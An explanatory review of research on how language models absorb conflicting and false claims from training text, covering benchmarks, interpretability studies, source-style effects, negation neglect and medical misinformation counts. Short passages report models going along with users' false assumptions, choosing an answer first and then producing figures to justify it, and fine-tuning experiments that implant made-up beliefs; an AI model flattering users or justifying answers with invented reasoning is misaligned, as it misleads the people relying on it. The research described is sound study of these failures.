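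Kang and Choi then tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on a rebalanced set of facts. They removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts whose answers appeared most often with their subjects, and compared this with removing the same number at random. When they removed half, GPT-J became better at the rare facts in the original training set and worse at the frequent ones. The rebalancing made almost no difference on facts held back for testing, so it had helped the model memorise particular rare facts while barely changing how it answered questions about others.

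This experiment left the pretraining text unchanged, so it can't show what a more balanced corpus would do. Chan and colleagues trained models from scratch on rebalanced text, and a similar preference for familiar country names became much weaker.

### Questions with two documented answers

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions to which web documents give two conflicting answers. For instance, some pages give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

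To find such cases, they searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, since these contain many rare facts. A language model compared pairs of pages that shared a topic or a name, and marked those that gave incompatible answers about the same thing. A second model wrote two questions about each of 4,127 conflicts, one naming the subject and one only describing it. The team kept a question only if a web search found independent, authoritative support for both answers and human reviewers approved it.

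They tested 32 models without documents or search. They told each model to give every value it recalled if reputable sources disagreed, or a single value if it knew only one. A response counted as complete if it contained both answers, partial if it contained one, and failed if it contained neither or endorsed a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses, although it had also written the questions and was one of the models tested. In a check of four models, it agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of responses and ranked the models in the same order.

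| Model | Both answers | One answer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 15.0% | 60.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models could almost always give at least one of the two answers, but gave both only about half the time. Across eight leading models, naming the subject in the question instead of describing it changed the share of complete answers by less than one percentage point.

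Larger models did better. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, complete answers rose from 1.7% to 32.3% and failures fell from 81.4% to 8.5%. But one-sided answers also rose, from 17.0% to 59.2%, because the largest model gave only one correct answer to many questions that the smallest had failed. When the smallest model gave at least one correct answer, it gave both 9% of the time, compared with 35% for the largest.

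*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a less favourable effect of model size. It studied pairs of facts whose prompts share some wording, which can lead a model to give the more popular fact instead of the rarer one. The error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the popularity ratio between the two facts, and also to the logarithm of model size. These findings may be compatible, because a larger model can know more minority accounts and still be more likely to give the popular answer when a prompt resembles a popular question.

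Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised the share of complete answers by 14.0 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.9 for the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. The gain was at most 4.4 points for the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Since reasoning gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS no new documents, they must have stored some of the answers they missed without it, or enough related information to work them out.

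The two smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with reasoning. When asked for Frederick Douglass's year of birth, the smallest gave both 1818 and 1817 without reasoning. With reasoning, its answer was that records consistently confirm 1818. But the declines were only about seven questions for one model and four for the other, so they may be due to chance.

### More documents for each side

Pan and colleagues also counted the documents that supported each answer, leaving out those they had used to write the question. They estimated how the outcomes change when one side's count rises and the other's stays the same. The counts are on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one standard deviation roughly multiplies the number of documents by a fixed factor.

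| Increase of one standard deviation | Both answers | One answer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More documents for the majority account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
| More documents for the minority account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

When more documents support the majority account, models give more one-sided answers, mostly because fewer responses fail. Of the 14.2-point rise in one-sided answers, 10.2 points correspond to a fall in failures and only 4.0 to a fall in complete answers, which give both accounts. If the added support simply made models omit the minority account, complete answers should have fallen more. Whether a model gives both accounts depends much more on how many documents support the minority account.

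A one-sided answer could also give the minority account, since the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two. In some examples, models mostly gave the majority account. When asked the price of the Freedom 251, a cheap phone, 24 of the 32 models gave one of the two documented prices, and none gave both. Almost all of the 24 gave the widely reported $4 rather than $7.

These estimates are associations, and they come from a public corpus that may differ from each model's training text. Documents that support a minority account may also differ in kind from those that don't. A page explaining why sources disagree about a date mentions both dates, so it would teach a model about the disagreement as well as add to the minority's count. The 1,094 questions come from only 402 separate disagreements, so the estimates are less certain than 1,094 independent questions would make them.

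For 206 of the questions, or 18.8%, none of the 32 models gave both answers. One is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, which early reports put at 78 and later ones at 80. Another is what cause of death Pakistani officials first announced for former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, where the documented answers are a skull fracture and a gunshot wound. For every question, at least one model recalled one of the answers, so no subject was unknown to all the models.

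A one-sided answer is sometimes correct. The 78 votes were an uncorrected tally, so a model that answers only 80 is accurate but gets a partial score. In other cases, the two answers don't really conflict. Most complete answers about Mother Teresa explained that she was born on 26 August and baptised on the 27th. Models gave both answers 38.9% of the time when the answers differed because of measurement or estimation, as with the death toll of the 1918 flu, but only 18.0% when sources directly contradicted each other.

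Documents support both answers, so ElephantBench can show that one account dominates, but not that a model asserts a common falsehood instead of the truth.

### Where conflicting facts sit inside a model

A model that gives one answer may still have stored the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for both answers by training four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer, and another thousand had one each. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions of the models without the contradicting biographies.

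They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activity at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions for both versions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, certainty kept rising for the version without contradictions but fell for the other as probability shifted to competing answers. The other three models also showed signs of conflict only in their last few layers.

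To find out which parts of the network controlled the choice, the team strengthened the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that contributed most to the original answer. In cases where a model had given the answer from the contradicting biography, this switched its output to the original answer 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The models therefore still stored the original claim.

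Interventions worked less well on real subjects. When Pham and colleagues trained the models on passages about real facts and on altered versions that contradicted them, strengthening the relevant heads switched the answer in only 48% to 78% of cases. Fewer heads supported just one of the two answers, perhaps because pretraining had already exposed the models to both in many other contexts.

The team also looked for a general mechanism that settles all such conflicts. For the invented people, replacing the activity of attention heads chosen separately for each conflict switched the answer in 68% to 98% of cases. Replacing only a shared set of heads, those that mattered in at least half of the conflicts, switched the answer in 5% to 52%. The shared set was smaller, which may explain some of the gap, and the study did not examine feed-forward layers, which earlier work has linked to factual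 recall. Still, the results suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and that the model outputs whichever fact the prompt activates more strongly.

The two versions of each invented person's biography appeared equally often in training, and the models gave the contradicting version for about half of the people. Frequency matching predicts this even split, but the experiment can't show whether a claim that appears in more documents produces a stronger signal. Testing that would require repeating one version more often than the other and measuring how much harder it becomes to switch the model's answer.

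## What besides the count decides which claim is learned?

A model can still favour one of two competing claims when both appear equally often in its training text. In experiments, the kind of error, the style of the writing and the apparent source have all influenced which claim the model favours. Labelling a claim as false can have surprisingly little effect.

### Errors that follow a rule

In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The correct solution had a support share of 50% in both.

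For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error-generating program could have produced (an average of 12 for random errors) and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

A model that matched the frequencies would score exactly 50%, because it would divide its probability between the two solutions in its training text and give none to the others.

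| Parameters | Random errors: all possible errors counted | Random errors: only the error in the corpus counted | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12M | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26M | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86M | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random. No model preferred the correct solution when the errors followed a single false rule. Scores with the false rule were a little below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. They were close to chance on problems whose solutions had the same length.

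The two columns for random errors show how much comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one can exaggerate a model's preference for the truth when the model spreads its probability over many possible mistakes. The largest model gave roughly 59% of the probability to the correct solution, 17% to the error in the corpus and 24% to errors that the corpus never paired with that problem. Comparing the correct solution with only the error in the corpus leaves out that 24% and gives the correct solution 77.6%, which makes the model's advantage over chance look three times as large as it is.

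The same kind of comparison undermined the first version of the preprint. Krestnikov had trained models on corpora with several false rules, one picked at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two, and he took this as his main evidence that models filter out errors they can't predict. When he later counted all the possible errors, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. He withdrew the argument, along with his claims that false rules push models below chance and that the preference for correct solutions appears at every size.

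The low scores of the smaller models in the first column don't show a preference for errors either. Small models give a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred in their training text. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. A weak preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in a small model.

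A later experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the list of possible errors fixed while varying how an error was selected for each problem. When the selection was random, the correct solution's share was 54.5–56.8%. When the selection followed a learnable rule based on one digit in the problem, the share fell to 43.1–44.7%. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the corpus, so the models hadn't simply learned the false system. Their predictions about the arithmetic may just have become less certain.

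A natural explanation is that a model can predict an error that follows a rule as easily as the truth, but has to memorise a random error. If so, we might expect the correct solution's share of probability to rise when the false rule takes more information to describe. Krestnikov tested this with rules that stored between 1 and 64 numbers and found no such rise. The single-number rule was also an exception to the main finding, since the largest model gave the correct solution a 55.6% share against it. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, but nobody has explained why its effect was different.

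The count still mattered a great deal. When a false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they favoured it in 90% of comparisons. When the errors were random, the correct solution did better than its frequency would predict, even when outnumbered. With four errors for every correct solution, its share was 36.1%, compared with 20% under frequency matching.

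These results come from one researcher's small models and mostly from formal maths, so they are only weak evidence about ordinary misinformation. But he also found that models did not prefer original Wikipedia paragraphs to versions that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". A conspiracy theory is probably more like that consistent kind of error than a random one, because its believers repeat the same names and explanations.

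### Formal writing and trusted sources

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of details that conflicted on every point. Five biographies gave one set in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and five gave the other set in another style, such as that of a novel. The team then checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability. A model that ignored style would assign the higher probability to each version about 50% of the time.

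| Preferred version | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Subject studied | Employer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
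| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 59.5% |

The preference was large for birth dates but often slight for other details. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even, as were social media and novels.

The test sentences were short and plain, so the model might have recalled whichever version had similar wording. To check this, the team repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The newspaper version still won 64.8% of the comparisons with the novel version.

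Other models had similar preferences of varying strength. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time but good spelling only 53.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, favoured each between 57% and 60% of the time. The preference for newspapers was stronger in larger Pythia models.

Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour styles that usually agree with the rest of their training text. They tested this by inventing two groups of newspapers and adding a newspaper's name to the start of some biographies. For some people, the model also read biographies with no named source, and most of these agreed with the first group. For other people, it read one biography from each group. The model came to favour the first group's version for these people too, although the counts were equal. The same preference appeared even when the only difference between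 the sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when the additional biographies agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, and reversed it when they agreed with novels nine times as often as with newspapers.

Frequency can thus influence a model indirectly. A source that agrees with the majority on many subjects may have more influence on what the model learns about a subject where it is outnumbered. But training can only pick up a source's agreement with other text, not its accuracy, so a source might gain the same influence by repeating popular errors.

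*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a related effect. A model was first trained on statements marked with one of two tags, one for reliable sources and one for unreliable ones. In the second stage of training, it learned new statements more fully when they carried the reliable tag. The proposed reason is that some documents are more useful than others for predicting the rest of the text. For instance, a Wikipedia article probably helps a model predict more text than a post on the forum 4chan does.

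These two experiments further trained existing models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to real data. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment provides some support from models trained from scratch, because marking useful passages greatly increased how much those models stored. But it compared useful text with junk, not two sources that contradict each other.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

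A model may also learn what truthful writers have in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors with similar habits and beliefs into "personas". The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that recognises the kind of author likely to have written a passage could continue it as that author would, even if most of the corpus contradicts that continuation.

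They looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early chat model, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it read a question, before it began to answer. The classifier could predict whether the answer would be true with up to about 70% accuracy. Always predicting "false" would have been right about 60% of the time, because that is how often Alpaca's answers were false. The classifier may also have detected false assumptions in the questions rather than a kind of author.

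The team then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic grader judged 39.0% of its answers true before this training and 74.4% after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 9.8%. Training on the same number of trivia questions lowered it to 24.4%, so question-answering practice alone didn't help. When the researchers graded the answers themselves, training on true answers raised the figure less, from 31.7% to 58.0%.

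Part of the improvement may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another test, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%. These results are better evidence that a model can learn to be untruthful in general than that it can learn to be truthful in general.

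To control who wrote what, Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by simulated authors. Each equation began with a label for its author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, one author might write that an operator applied to 3 and 2 gives 5, while another writes that it gives 1. Some authors used all four operators in the training data. Others used only three, and the model had to predict how they would use the fourth.

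In one corpus, two of the three authors who used every operator were usually right about all of them, and the third was usually wrong about all of them. The model gave the true answer about the fourth operator for a new author who had been right about the first three. In another corpus, each of the three authors was right about only two operators. The model tended to give the false answer for the same new author, because the most similar author it had read was wrong about the fourth operator. A corpus that contains all the true answers may therefore not be enough for a model to learn what truthful authors have in common, unless some of its authors are right about many things at once.

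The model seemed to work out both answers whichever author it was imitating. A classifier could identify the true answer from the model's internal activity 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, far more often than it could identify answers to an unrelated operation. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that a model can store a claim it doesn't output. It also suggests that further training could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it gives, without teaching it new facts.

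Real documents don't fit these equations exactly, because they rarely begin with a label that reliably identifies the author, and truthful writers sometimes disagree.

### Documents that call their own claims false

A model that tracks which text is trustworthy should not learn a claim from a document that says the claim is made up. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this with six made-up claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated many documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the claim was false and readers should not believe it. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, on the documents about that claim.

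Before training, 2.5% of the model's answers treated the claims as true. After training on the documents with warnings, 88.6% did, almost as many as after training on the same documents without warnings (92.4%). The test included both direct and indirect questions, so the model was not just repeating memorised sentences. But when the researchers put the documents with warnings in the original model's prompt, only 15.3% of its answers treated the claims as true. The model could interpret the warnings in its prompt, but training on them did not have the same effect.

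Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect. It persisted when they put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and it also occurred in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. Other qualifications didn't prevent it either. A smaller Qwen3.5 model accepted claims more than 97% of the time after training on text that described them as fictional or as having only a 3% chance of being true.

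Two changes to the documents did reduce acceptance of the false claims. Acceptance fell to 39.9% when the documents also said what actually happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race. When the denial was part of the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", acceptance was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

The claim with 7% acceptance was that an invented man named Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly, but it still tended to fill a blank after his name with "dentist". When the team stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry, acceptance fell to 1.6%. The documents that said he was not a dentist had evidently linked his name with the word, a small effect of co-occurrence.

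These denials worked much better than Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals might suggest. Adding "not" made little difference there, but it was added only in the test, after the models had been trained on positive statements. Mayne and colleagues trained their models on the denials many times.

A model could in principle learn to expect the Olympic story only after a warning that it is false. To test this, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents that described a made-up 2015 eruption of Vesuvius and warned that it was false, together with answers that denied the eruption. The model learned to deny the eruption and predicted the documents as well as a model trained without the denials. But when the researchers removed the denials and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to assert the eruption again. The training objective therefore allows a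 model to learn such documents without accepting their claim, but training tends to produce the simpler behavior of treating the claim as true.

This is strong evidence about fine-tuning, but any conclusion about pretraining is an inference. The researchers trained each model on many documents about one invented claim, whereas a pretraining corpus usually also contains documents that describe what really happened. Pretrained models can also identify Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels are written as if their events were real. If the effect occurs in pretraining, a fact-checking page that retells a rumour at length under the heading "False" could make a model more likely to repeat the rumour. Negating the rumour in each sentence would be safer.

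The results are also evidence against the idea that models have a general mechanism for distinguishing reliable text from unreliable text. Mayne and colleagues suggest that any such mechanism either is weaker than one might expect or doesn't extend to explicit warnings.

### Fame in place of the facts

A model may have learned the right facts and still choose the more famous item when asked to compare two. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two peppers is hotter. They also asked the models for each item's figure separately. On average, ranking the pairs by a model's own figures gave the right answer considerably more often than asking it to compare them. The smallest models did barely better than guessing in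 direct comparisons.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The team used the most confident of three numerical answers and, if a reply contained several numbers, the one closest to the truth. For direct comparisons, it counted the answers to every wording of the question. But the models' choices also followed a clear pattern that was unrelated to their numerical answers.

Longer rivers and higher mountains tend to be more famous, so Lehmann and colleagues had to separate fame from the right answer to measure its effect. They selected questions so that the more popular item, judged by page views, was right exactly half the time. They also balanced the order of the two names, how closely each name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own figures gave the right ranking, so that every combination of the four features appeared equally often.

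On these questions, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct answer was also the more popular one. For a model that is right 60% of the time overall, a ratio of 1.2 means about 65% accuracy when the correct answer is more popular and 55% when it is less popular. The order of the names mattered more. The smallest Qwen3 model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct answer came in the position it favoured.

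Larger models relied more on their own figures when making direct comparisons. A simple formula based on popularity, word associations and order predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' figures did. The largest models tended to use their figures when these were accurate or far apart, and shortcuts otherwise. This explains why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did worse at direct comparisons than some much larger models, even though the two smaller models' figures ranked the pairs more accurately.

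Chan and colleagues also found the early preference for frequent names, which they had seen in their small models, when they tested saved versions of OLMo 2 on nine kinds of comparison. They asked each question in both directions, for example which country is larger and which is smaller. After the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on 9 billion tokens, the frequency of the names was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine questions that asked for the smaller value, for which the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model was therefore choosing by frequency rather than by partial knowledge of the answers.

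On questions about the area of countries, this model began to choose by actual size after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did, and continued to choose mainly by the position of the names.

Reasoning before answering helps less than one might expect. When Lehmann and colleagues had three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the answers and the models' own figures rose by about as much. If the models had recalled both figures and compared them, their answers would have matched those figures almost every time. In many of the examples the team read, the model instead chose an answer first and then produced figures to justify it.

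## What happens when the most repeated claim is false?

Frequency matching implies that a model will assert a false claim if most of the relevant training text contains it. To test this, researchers need questions whose false answer appears more often than the true one in the corpus. To find such questions, they must count both answers, which the best-known research on misconceptions did not do.

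### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The model may not have learned the patterns in its training text well enough. GPT-3, for example, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. Or the false answer may be a likely continuation of the question, given the training text. The paper calls such an answer an imitative falsehood. A larger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it imitates human writing more closely, including its errors.

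TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94% of a sample of 250.

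Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Part of this decline may come from the scoring, which counted vague answers and "I don't know" as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. But GPT-J was also 12% less truthful than the smallest model in its family on a multiple-choice test, where models couldn't give vague answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that test.

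Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd wording had caused the errors. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. On the original questions, larger GPT-Neo and GPT-J models also did worse than smaller ones, although the team had not used these models to select the questions.

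These checks make it likely that the models learned the misconceptions from text, but they don't show that the false answers outnumbered the true ones. Lin and colleagues believed that many of their questions concerned claims that people often make, but they didn't search a corpus to check. A false answer can be likely for other reasons. Many pages presumably mention seven years of bad luck as a superstition without endorsing it, so "mirror" and "bad luck" may co-occur often even if the claim has a low support share. GPT-3 also stated that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction, though few documents can have claimed that real systems follow them.

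In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) found indirect evidence about the likelihood GPT-2 assigns to conspiracy theories, without access to its training text. They had the model continue neutral openings such as "The Earth is" 20 times for each of 17 topics, and asked people whether each continuation affirmed a known conspiracy theory. The proportion affirming one rose as the temperature fell, so the theories must have been among the likelier continuations for some topics, including the Moon landing and 9/11. But the proportion dropped slightly under greedy decoding, which suggests that something else was likelier for other topics.

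The finding that larger models do worse is now mostly of historical interest. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) note that current models approach human scores on a newer version of TruthfulQA, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. They also show that these scores are hard to interpret, because a simple classifier that never saw the questions picked the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. They trained it on six features of the answers, such as the number of words and negations. Without the count of negations, its accuracy was 62.5%.

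The true answers are often denials, so a model that learned to contradict popular-sounding claims could score well without knowing which are false. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the six features are almost useless. Their criticism applies to high scores on the newer version, but it doesn't explain why 2021 models did badly when they wrote their own answers.

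### Counting both sides of a medical claim

Jia and colleagues did count, for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims. They searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama for documents containing both of a claim's keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". Many pages contained both words by chance, so the team looked for documents in which the two were within 200 characters of each other, and took up to 100 for each claim. If GPT-4o labelled s of these documents as supporting the claim, a as opposing it and u as neither, then

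support share = s / (s + a)

endorsing documents = N · c · s / (s + a + u)

where N is the number of documents containing both keywords, and c is the fraction of the documents examined in which the keywords were close together.

Suppose a million documents contain both keywords, and the team examines 400 of them to find 100 with the keywords close together, so c is 100/400, or 0.25. If 20 of the 100 support the claim, 30 oppose it and 50 do neither, the support share is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. The estimated number of endorsing documents is 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 50,000.

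The table lists all twelve claims in order of their support share in Dolma. C4 dates from before the pandemic, so it has no figures for two of the claims about COVID.

| Claim | Support share, Dolma | Endorsing documents, Dolma | Support share, C4 | Support share, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
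| Gerson therapy (a diet) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Masks reduce oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation (removal of metals) treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
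| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach) treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

Only three of these claims had majority support in Dolma. The claim that vaccines cause autism had by far the most documents endorsing it, but judging by its support share, about 100,000 others opposed it. Some documents in Dolma also opposed true claims. Of the documents that took a side on the statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% opposed it, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

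Jia and colleagues compared these figures with the answers of three models trained on public corpora or close equivalents: OLMo (Dolma), Flan T5 (C4) and Alpaca (RedPajama). None of the models denied that fluoridated water increases the risk of cancer or that magnets are effective for arthritis. These two claims had the highest support shares across the corpora, above 50% in each. The magnet claim had fewer than 1% as many endorsing documents in Dolma as the claim about vaccines and autism, so it seems that models can fail to deny a claim even when the number of documents endorsing it isn't large.

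Across all twelve claims, the relationship was weak. The team scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for an endorsement, then added the scores for two differently worded questions. The total correlated at 0.28 with the support share and −0.20 with the number of endorsing documents. Jia and colleagues describe neither correlation as strong. With twelve claims, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.6 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

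They also compared the six claims with the highest support shares with the other six. OLMo averaged 0.67 on the first group and 0.33 on the second, and Alpaca averaged 1.50 and 0.50. When they grouped the claims by the number of endorsing documents instead, OLMo's averages were equal and Alpaca's was higher for the claims with fewer documents. So the support share predicted endorsement better than the number of documents did in both models. But OLMo's difference is two points in total, which could come from one answer changing from a denial to an endorsement.

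The shares are also rough. A share of 61% could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 71% even if all 100 sampled documents took a side, and the range is wider because a substantial fraction did not. Many of those were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. GPT-4o labelled the documents, and a single author labelled the answers. The three models are old and have only 7 to 11 billion parameters. Endorsing documents in Dolma came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. If models give more weight to formal writing, as Li and colleagues' experiments suggest, these documents may have less influence than their number implies.

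### Questions that assume the claim is true

The wording of the question made a clearer difference. Jia and colleagues asked the same three models and Llama 3.1 about each claim in two ways, for example "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" and "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" They collected 48 answers to each kind of question. When asked whether there was evidence, the models endorsed the claim in 10% of answers and denied it in 85%. When the question assumed the claim was true, they endorsed it in 31% and denied it in 54%. Models with additional medical training did no better overall, endorsing 17% of the claims when asked about evidence and 27% when the question assumed the claim was true.

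Frequency may partly explain this, because a claim that most documents oppose can still be the majority view in the text that most resembles the question. The support share covers every document that takes a side, but a model's probabilities depend on the words that come before the answer. A page that discusses "how vaccines cause autism" is more likely to endorse the claim than a typical page about vaccines and autism. Suppose that 310 of 1,000 documents endorse the claim and 690 oppose it, and that this kind of wording appears in 10% of the endorsing documents but only 1% of the opposing ones. Then 31 endorsing documents and about 7 opposing ones contain such wording, so the claim's support share among them is 82%.

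Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for every answer. When asked how vaccines contain microchips, Flan T5 gave a technical-sounding explanation, although only an estimated one document in C4 endorsed the idea. The model probably composed an answer to fit the question. Post-training may also have taught some of these models to go along with users' assumptions.

### Errors with and without a source

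In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training text for the origins of false statements, looking for both the error and the correct fact. Sometimes the corpus contains the false claim, perhaps in a context where it was true, and sometimes it contains the correct fact but the model gets it wrong anyway. A corpus can also contain both, such as accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false ones that he was born in Kenya. If it contains neither, the model has made something up.

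The proportions varied greatly between tasks. One task was to write Python programs, which usually import packages of existing code. The team checked each package that a model imported against Python's official index, then searched a corpus for the names of those that didn't exist. Of 73 nonexistent packages that OLMo imported, 28 (38%) appeared in Dolma, its training corpus. For seven Llama and GPT models, whose training text isn't public, the team searched C4 or OpenWebText instead and found between 42% and 72% of each model's nonexistent packages.

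Many of the source documents were probably correct. Some package names referred to a file in the programmer's own project, and others to code in another language or a package that has since become obsolete, so the models had apparently used real names in the wrong setting. Some matches may also be coincidences, since the invented names included "container" and "my_class", which could appear in any large collection of code. Ravichander and colleagues didn't compare how many documents contained each invented name with how many contained a suitable real one, so these results don't show that models repeat the most common claim when it is false.

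In other tasks, the corpus usually didn't contain the error. When Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. Some models also described meetings between people who could never have met. One question asked about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. For 100 invented meetings from each of three models, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

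A correct source in the prompt doesn't prevent errors either. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements in news summaries by the more accurate models. In 83 of them, the model misrepresented something in the article it was summarising, and in the other 17 it added outside information. Repeated falsehoods are therefore only one source of error, and a minor one for some tasks.

### Facts that used to be true

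A majority can also be wrong because the world has changed. Suppose a company had the same chief executive for eight years and has had a new one for a year, and that 1,000 documents a year name whoever holds the post. Every document was true when it was written, but only 1,000 of the 9,000 name the current chief executive, a support share of 11%.

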